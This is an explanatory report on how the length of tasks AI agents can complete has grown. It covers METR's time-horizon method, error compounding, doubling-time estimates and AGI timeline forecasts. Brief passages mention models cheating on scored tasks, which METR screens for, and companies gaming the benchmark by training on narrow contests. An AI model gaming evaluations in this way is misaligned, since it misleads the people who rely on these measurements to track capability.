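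Zhao showed in November 2026 that this conclusion doesn't follow. If the 80% length on a curve like METR's is at most a quarter of the 50% length, as it is for Opus 4.5, exactly the same curve could have been produced by a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard or by a mixture of tasks in which the hazard rises.

Repeated runs help separate these cases by showing whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. In Zhao's main analysis of METR's newer data, nine of the ten leading models appeared to have a hazard that rises during a task, the opposite of Hamilton's result. But this finding disappears for all ten models when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with real people. It also depends on the assumption that the opening of a long task is no harder than a short task.

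Nobody knows how long a task today's models can do reliably, which is a practical problem for forecasters. Ord points out that Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's but gives a 99% length one-twentieth as long. Forecast dates also depend on whether the forecaster uses the 50% or the 80% length. On Ana's trend of one doubling every four months, the 80% length would reach any given level six and a half months after the 50% length if the hazard were constant, or nearly 14 months after it if the ratio between the two lengths were the same as Opus 4.5's.

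### Accuracy falls inside long tasks

To observe steps directly, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Without a chain of thought, though, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

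Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the models' earlier mistakes remained in their input. To show this, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the more new errors the model made. Very large models were nearly perfect on turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but they also became less accurate when those answers contained errors. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It may occur because language models learn to continue text in a likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

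Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The chain of thought also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without it, none of the large models could do more than six, but with it DeepSeek-R1 did over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432 and GPT-5 did 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 additions and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 2,000.

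These results are for models from 2025. The steps in the single-turn test do not strictly depend on each other, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups. Sinha and colleagues also say that progress on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, since real agents must choose among many possible actions.

A chain of thought doesn't make accuracy constant either. Zhao's arithmetic chains had strictly dependent steps, and the models wrote out their reasoning. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each. It got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the same first 48 steps when the chain continued to 96.

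The cause was largely the longer list of numbers in the question, although for Qwen3-8B the extra numbers added only 144 tokens. Because $p$ itself depends on $n$, extrapolating from accuracy on short chains with $p^n$ overestimates how long a chain the model can manage. This dependence also undermines the assumption behind the rising hazards in METR's data. A longer task might be harder from its first minute, and we can't distinguish this from a rising hazard using only data on whether the agent finished.

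### Why puzzle scores collapsed

Researchers had earlier taken failures on long problems as evidence of a limit on reasoning itself. *Faith and Fate* (2023) argued that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are limited in their ability to solve compositional problems, which require combining the results of many smaller steps. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) became the best-known example. It compared models with and without a long chain of thought on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, making each puzzle larger until the models failed. The models without a chain of thought did as well or better on small puzzles, while those with one did better on medium puzzles. The accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on the largest puzzles, which the paper described as a fundamental limitation.

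The simple formula also predicts a sudden collapse for a model whose reasoning never changes. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that is 99.9% accurate per move would solve 60% of puzzles with nine disks, 36% with ten, under 2% with twelve and almost none with thirteen. Sinha and colleagues interpret the result as a failure of execution, in which the models knew the correct plan, since they followed it for many moves, but then made an error in carrying it out.

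*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected instead that some of the puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed. It also objected that the scoring required models to print every move, when models can only produce a limited amount of text. A 15-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves, which would fill over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. A model that wrote a short program to generate the moves would have shown that it understood the puzzle. The comment also argued that solution length is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty.

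These objections weaken the claim of a fundamental limit, but the models still failed. An employer who needs 10,000 correct ledger entries would not care whether the AI failed at reasoning or at execution.

### A million steps without an error

A few months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reported a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes a little over a million moves. A single model would need an error rate of at most about one in 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of doing this. To get around this requirement, the system gave each move to a separate agent, asked for several answers to each move, and accepted the first answer to lead every other by a set number of votes, $k$. It also threw out answers with warning signs of an error.

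Voting works well when each agent is usually right. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, each vote is right with probability 0.99, and the votes are independent. If an answer needs a lead of $k$ votes to win, the wrong answer wins with probability of about $(0.01/0.99)^k$. With a lead of three votes, that is about one in a million, so the system would finish the puzzle without an error about a third of the time. With a lead of four, it would do so 99% of the time. The extra accuracy requires only a few more answers per move.

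Giving each move to a new agent also prevents earlier mistakes from causing later ones. In the version that *LEAD* tests, the model sees only the current position of the disks and returns one move and the position that results. Zhao found a similar benefit with the arithmetic chains, though the model had to be given the correct intermediate result. When Qwen3-8B restarted from that result at step 25, its error rate on the second half fell to that of a short chain.

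Each agent in the million-step system worked out only one move. The system's designers already knew that the puzzle splits into moves and that an agent needs only the current position to choose the next one. By METR's rule about maths problems, solving the puzzle this way is closer to doing a very short task a million times than to doing one very long task, although the moves have to happen in order.

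Open-ended work rarely has these properties. A scientist who spends a year on a new drug doesn't start with a list of steps, and deciding what to try next is most of the difficulty. Voting helps little when there are many acceptable answers, and it makes the wrong answer more likely to win when most agents make the same mistake, such as when each vote is right only 40% of the time. Still, the result shows that an AI system with an error rate of 1% per step is not necessarily limited to 69 steps on work that people know how to divide and check.

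### Reasoning without writing anything down

Task length can grow because models get better at each step and because they are allowed to write more steps. One way to estimate how much each contributes is to forbid the chain of thought and require an immediate answer. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, did this for 14 models on 43 benchmarks and estimated each model's time horizon, again in human time. The horizon without a chain of thought doubled about every 373 days and reached three minutes with GPT-5.5.

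METR's seven-month doubling time for agents that can write out their reasoning and use tools amounts to 1.7 doublings a year, compared with one a year for immediate answers. If the two sets of tasks were comparable, about two-fifths of the growth would come from something other than better immediate answers, such as longer chains of thought, better use of tools and better recovery from errors. On the four-month doubling time that Ana assumes, the share would be two-thirds. These shares are only rough, because METR's tasks are mostly software projects, while many of those in *Think Fast* are short questions and puzzles. Still, they suggest that a forecaster who extends METR's trend is also assuming that developers will keep finding gains from longer reasoning and better tools.

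The slower trend underestimated progress in its first test. *Think Fast* forecast that the horizon without a chain of thought would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026 the same researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Growing from 3 minutes to 19, near the low end of that range, would have taken 2.7 years on the slower trend.

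The new estimate is rough, because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. Fitting a curve to the real results alone gives a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers got 19 minutes by adding ten imaginary benchmarks with very long tasks and assuming the model would score zero on them. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead gives nine minutes.

The scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence of the jump, since they don't depend on imaginary tasks. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, scores rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics, from 1% to 55% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and from 63% to 100% on a test that requires following a chain of up to ten look-ups before answering. This last test counts steps in the strict sense, though only a small number of them, and GPT-6 Astra completes it without writing down intermediate results. However, GPT-6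 Astra still solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles.

Accuracy also rose by about 12 percentage points when the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each competition mathematics question. The numbers contain no reasoning, but they give the model more computation before it has to answer. So part of the benefit of a chain of thought may come from the extra computation rather than the steps in the text.

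The model's design may also have changed. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it passes its internal results through some of the same layers several times before it produces a token. This would allow more dependent steps between written tokens. It could explain the jump, but comparing two finished models can't separate its effect from the effects of OpenAI's other changes. If recurrent depth is the explanation, the 373-day doubling time applies to an older kind of model, and extending it would give dates that are too late.

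## How fast has the length of tasks that AI can complete grown?

METR now estimates that the length of tasks that leading AI agents can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. In March 2025, it first estimated that the length doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold each year. Part of the difference is a real speed-up, and the rest comes from changes in METR's tasks and the choice of years the trend line covers.

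### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks that a program can score. The collection it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. Five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research engineering problems, and the other 66 are short tasks. The shortest task takes a person about a second and the longest takes more than 20 hours.

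METR times the tasks by hiring professionals with about five years of experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, it lists the task at four hours. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

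Each model then tries each task six to eight times. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR's staff check suspicious passes for cheating. In a note from March 2026, METR sets out the logistic curve that it fits to each model's results. With a little rearranging, the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success on it, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half whatever $\beta$ is, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Setting $p(t)$ to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, $h \cdot (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

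For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's corrected 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Those figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6. On that curve, the model should succeed at 98% of one-minute tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks.

The 12-hour figure is how long such tasks take people, not how long Opus 4.6 works or what share of a job it can do.

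Some tasks closely resemble each other, so METR groups them into about 80 families and gives less weight to each task in a large family. A family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones. METR estimates the margin of error by repeating the calculation many times with families, tasks and attempts drawn at random from its data. For Claude Opus 4.5, this gave an interval of 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320 minutes.

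The doubling time comes from a second fit. METR takes the models that were the best at their release, plots their horizons on a log scale against their release dates, and draws a straight line through the points. The January 2026 measurements cover only 11 such models.

### The doubling times that METR has published

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first published by Kwa, West and colleagues in March 2025, found that the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons at 80% were about a fifth as long. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, which are more like ordinary work.

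In January 2026 METR replaced this first suite of 170 tasks with the suite of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a scoring program had errors or a task was easy to cheat on. The table compares the doubling times of the 50% horizon under the two suites.

| Trend measured from | First suite (170 tasks) | January 2026 suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
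| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the 196-day doubling time for the trend since 2019 uses the old measurements for those models.

The starting year affects the estimated doubling time more than the choice of task suite does. In the January data, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the doubling time, while switching suites shortens it by about a fifth at most. Estimates of seven months and three months may therefore come from the same chart. A later start captures the recent pace better but leaves fewer models to fit. Even for the trend since 2023, METR's interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days.

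The new suite made the line steeper because it lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones, although the models themselves had not changed. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

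The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but people had timed only five of the 31. The other 26 have estimated times. These estimates matter most for the strongest models, whose horizons depend on the longest tasks.

The suite soon became too easy. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. According to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so METR could barely distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one. This is why the notice in May described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

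On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite with much longer tasks, including some open-ended ones that require judgment. Faisal, citing The Information, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and says the trend is still exponential. But the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so it extends the range of the measurements without fixing the old suite's weakness on its longest tasks.

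A rough check on individual models gives a similar rate. On the January suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about a year later, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. GPT-6 Astra, which was out by September 2026, has a horizon of about a working week. If that is 40 hours, the horizon doubled another 1.7 times in seven months, or once every four months. The four-month figure is less certain because it compares results from two different suites.

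### How far the estimates depend on METR's choices

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every curve too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In the March note, METR also tested other reasonable analytic choices. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to these choices because it was the strongest model, so its horizon was closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths.

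| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| List no task at more than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for random error in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out the public tasks and correct for random error | 5 hours 20 minutes |

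METR considers the mix of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. About 15% of the tasks are public, and for most models the 50% horizon changes by only 5–10% without them. Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, or almost five hours, and nearly all of that drop comes from the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded at one of these, training a small chat model, while Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is just very good at problems of this kind.

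The first suite had even fewer tasks at some lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only six of its tasks were two to four hours long, and most of those came from cybersecurity contests. A company could have raised its model's horizon by training it for such contests, even if the model got no better at anything else.

The estimated horizon depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails a task that should be trivial. A steep logistic curve would make such a failure almost impossible, so the best fit is a shallow curve, which also falls slowly at the long end, where there are few tasks to pull it down. Counting every attempt at a short task as a success makes the curve steeper. This lowers the 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though the change can only improve Opus 4.6's record, and nearly doubles the 80% horizon to over two hours. When METR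 tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, the results for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and two for the 80% horizon.

The human times are also very noisy. METR found that four-fifths of timed attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and four-fifths of estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, which would make the strongest models' horizons too high. In a suite with few tasks as long as 25 hours, a task METR lists at that length is more likely to be a shorter task listed too high than a longer task listed too low.

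METR estimated how far the horizons were inflated by error in the human task times. It added more random error to those times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This gave a corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. The correction is very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

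An error that affects all tasks by the same factor would not change the doubling time. If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves, and a forecast that extends the trend is off by one doubling, or less than four months. Errors that grow with task length are worse because they change the doubling time itself. Suppose the best horizon actually rises from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, but METR lists the eight-hour tasks at 16 hours. The measured horizon then doubles four times, giving a doubling time of three months instead of four.

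METR's correction for random error has this second form, since it barely changes the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Applying it to Opus 4.6 would lengthen the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 3.4 months to about 4.1 months.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks at every step of the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR ignores people's failed attempts, and counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR's correction for random error lowers them.

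ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might affect the estimated doubling time. If the people who were timed doing the hardest tasks were also the most skilled, METR would underestimate how long those tasks take a typical expert, and the real growth in horizons would be faster than the chart shows.

So the recent doubling time is much better established than any one model's horizon. Ana can be fairly confident that task length has lately been doubling every three to five months, but her 40-hour starting point could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

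### Do other measures show the same speed?

METR has also estimated horizons outside software and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differ greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is one hundredth as long as software's and also doubles every 3.6 months, that field is about two years behind.

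The horizon for answers without a chain of thought had been growing far more slowly, doubling about once a year, until GPT-6 Astra broke the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got a similar estimate of 30 minutes using only mathematics.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single capability score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, then finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The fitted curve has the same S-shape as METR's, but the difficulties come from AI scores rather than from how long tasks take humans. This lets Epoch AI compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long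 as other models were tested on both models' benchmarks.

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The order depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a version of the index that uses only mathematics, but on the version for software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. By November 2026 two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top places on the main index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

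An ECI point doesn't correspond to any number of hours, so the two measures can be compared only by how much their growth has sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 suite, estimates that the horizon has recently grown tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on METR's original trend. The recent line is therefore about 1.9 times as steep on a log scale. The ECI of the best models also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. Since Epoch AI doesn't use METR's human times, this is good evidence that the speed-up is not just a result of METR's timings or its choice of tasks.

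The same post attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful answers. It predicted that growth would slow back down in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computing budget. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, which is almost exactly tenfold growth a year, shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

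*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a forum thread that has run since 2024, argues that the 2024 speed-up happened only at OpenAI, which led the field at the time and had just introduced models that reason at length. Anthropic's ECI scores kept rising at their old pace until late 2025, then also began to rise about twice as fast. Each company has sped up once, and the best models overall are not improving four times as fast as before.

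EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR measured the acceleration on AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. METR thought that AI's help with research had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence for this. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. That would have raised the pace of progress once, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could keep raising it.

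Outsiders can't easily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But the timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation at least as well, since OpenAI had a speed-up of the same size in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it.

Scores on single benchmarks are a poor guide to how fast AI is improving, because the relative size of two gains depends on the unit, and neither percentage points nor log-odds is the correct one. Without a chain of thought, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.5 by 54 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and by 38 on competition mathematics. The gain on the puzzles is 1.4 times as large in percentage points, but 2.9 times as large in log-odds, the unit that the ECI's S-shaped curve is based on.

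*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Saying that progress is accelerating requires such a scale. Without one, progress can accelerate on one measure and stay steady on another, even though neither measure is wrong.

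METR's chart probably has an easy stretch from about 2 to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as they get longer. The best models crossed this stretch between late 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. It may explain some of the fast growth in those years. Horizons have kept doubling just as quickly since then, which the easy stretch can't explain because every later record lies above it.

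### Why did pretraining loss break from its trend?

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure, pretraining loss, that had behaved quite differently. Before developers train a language model to answer questions, they train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

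OpenAI's data give the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same internal code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year and then at a rate of 14% a year.

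The ratio of seven is approximate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology news site, gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. However, neither the ECI nor METR's own counterpart, the METR Capability Index (MCI), shows a break at that time.

On 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. They think benchmark scores depend on how well a model predicts text and how well it uses a long answer to reason. Pretraining loss captures only the first ability, while the ECI and MCI capture both because they let models write as much as they need. If OpenAI improved the two abilities at different times, the indices could rise steadily while the rate of improvement in loss changed. METR labels the note as unfinished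 research.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that, according to the same article, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores but hardly changed the loss. This explains why OpenAI's benchmark results improved quickly in the years before 2026 while its loss barely moved.

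METR's proposal doesn't fully account for 2026. If better prediction raises benchmark scores, a loss that suddenly falls seven times as fast should push the indices above their old trend. They would stay on it only if the gains from longer reasoning slowed at about the same time. That could have happened, perhaps because OpenAI moved computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, but the proposal depends on some such coincidence. Alternatively, the loss on OpenAI's private code may have little to do with most of what benchmarks test.

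gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the break itself more simply. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and in early 2026 it solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, is consistent with this. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different data, so their loss values can't be compared directly.

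If gw is right, the steep part of OpenAI's curve is a recovery from a delay, and the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. With less than a year of data since the break, it is too early to tell.

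## How is the trend turned into a date?

To get a date from the trend, a forecaster needs the current time horizon, its doubling time and a threshold, which is the horizon at which the forecaster would say that the milestone has arrived. The calculation is the one Ana and Ben did:

$$\text{months to threshold} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{threshold}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

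If the current horizon is 40 hours, about a working week, it has to double 2.1 times to reach a working month of 167 hours, which is 4.2 times as long. That takes about 7 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or 14 months at its first published doubling time of 7 months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace and 40 at the slower one.

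Making the threshold $k$ times higher adds $\log_2 k$ doublings, whatever the current horizon is. A working year is 12 times a working month, so reaching it takes 3.6 more doublings, or 13 months at the faster pace. Going from one working year to ten would add only another 12 months.

These figures use the 50% horizon, but most employers would expect a worker to succeed at more than half of their projects. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio also holds for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon is 4 hours, and reaching each threshold at 80% reliability takes 3.3 more doublings. With the ratio of a fifth that METR found for early 2025 models, it would take 2.3 more.

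The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays the same. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

$$t = 10d\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

The table gives the wait in months under both assumptions.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Steady, 3.6 months | Steady, 7 months | Shrinking, from 3.6 months | Shrinking, from 7 months |
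|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month at 50% | 2.1 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Working year at 50% | 5.6 | 20 | 40 | 16 | 31 |
| Working month at 80% | 5.4 | 19 | 38 | 16 | 30 |
| Working year at 80% | 9.0 | 32 | 63 | 22 | 43 |

With shrinking doubling times, the wait can never exceed $10d$. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon would become infinite after three years, so even a threshold of a thousand working years would be reached before 2030. But over the next two doublings, the steady and shrinking trends differ by less than two weeks. METR's estimates for single models can be wrong by a factor of two, so we can't use them to tell which trend we are on until long after the choice of trend has changed people's forecasts.

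### What length of task stands for a human worker?

The case for a month is that people do much of their office work in projects lasting a few weeks. An AI that could finish any such project alone, report back and take on the next one could hold many jobs. Sarma and colleagues use a similar length more cautiously, advising governments to drop the assumptions behind late AGI dates once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

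However, models may already have a month-long horizon on some software tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the 50% horizon of public models on easily checked software tasks at between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026, if the AI's budget was about what a human would cost. Redwood Research thought the horizon at high reliability, such as 90%, was much shorter. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours. So a threshold of "one month" could already have been reached or could be nearly four doublings away, depending on which tasks count.

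A year seems a better threshold to people who think employees are valuable mainly for what they have learned on the job. An engineer who has maintained a payment system for a year knows which odd piece of code prevents a failure every December. METR's task times leave out most of this knowledge, so a forecaster might require a longer horizon to compensate.

There may also be no finite task length that is enough. An AI could complete self-contained projects of any size and still be unable to learn a job over time or judge which project is worth doing. Its horizon could then pass ten years without the AI being able to replace any worker.

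A second argument for the same conclusion leads to earlier dates. METR takes its human times from people who finished the task, so an AI that could do whatever those people can do would succeed at tasks of every length and have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, the trend must speed up before then. It might speed up because long tasks require many of the same skills. An AI that can plan, keep notes and recover from mistakes over one year probably needs few new skills to work for two. This argument is sound, but we can't use it to determine whether the speed-up begins next year or in 2045.

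### How the AI Futures Project revised its forecast

The AI Futures Project had to make all of these choices to date its Automated Coder, the AI that a company would keep rather than its human software engineers. In April 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5, because METR's new task suite had shown a steeper trend and newly tested models had stayed on it. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because of "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

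The formula shows roughly how much each change mattered. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which would have to double 12.3 times to reach three working years. Cutting the threshold to one year removes 1.6 of those doublings and brings the date forward by about 6 months. Shortening each of the 12.3 doublings by a month and a half brings it forward by about 18 months.

Even after both changes, steady doubling from Opus 4.6's release would give September 2029, more than a year later than Kokotajlo's median. The project's model gets an earlier date because it allows the horizon to grow superexponentially and AI to speed up AI research. As an illustration, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the date is May 2028.

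The change of threshold was a judgment, since nobody had seen a company replace its engineers with AI at any horizon. Presumably Kokotajlo found Opus 4.6 more useful than he had expected from a model with an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, and inferred that full automation might also need a shorter horizon than he had thought. Someone less impressed by the model could have kept the threshold at three years.

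By August the forecasters were unhappy with this part of the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It also says that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different dates. The project therefore added two other measures, coding uplift and revenue.

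Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the project extrapolates the uplift minus 1. If the uplift is $U_0$ today and an Automated Coder corresponds to $U^*$, the formula becomes

$$\text{months} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time and 20 for an Automated Coder, with the uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

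The choice of threshold affects the date less than the present uplift does. The threshold is 32 in the median case of the project's full model, and using 32 instead of 20 delays the date by only three and a half months. The present uplift is also much harder to estimate. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April survey of Anthropic's staff, the geometric mean of the answers was 4. With the rest of Kokotajlo's numbers unchanged, starting at 4 gives a date of September 2027, and starting at 1.04 gives spring 2030.

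Records of finished work can help narrow this range, but they also need interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies an uplift of more than 2 for researchers' work as a whole, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before. It may be worth less, because AI may write longer programs to do the same thing. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

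Revenue is easy to measure, but a forecast based on it still needs a threshold for AGI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the model, started from revenue of about $20 billion a year for the leading AI companies, growing 4.1 times a year. At that rate, revenue reaches $100 trillion, close to the yearly output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The same text says that nobody knows what revenue would count as AGI. The growth rate has also varied. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives 3.2-fold growth for 2024, 4.7-fold for 2025 and an annualised 8-fold for 2026 up to the time of writing, partly because fast-growing Anthropic had become a larger share of the total.

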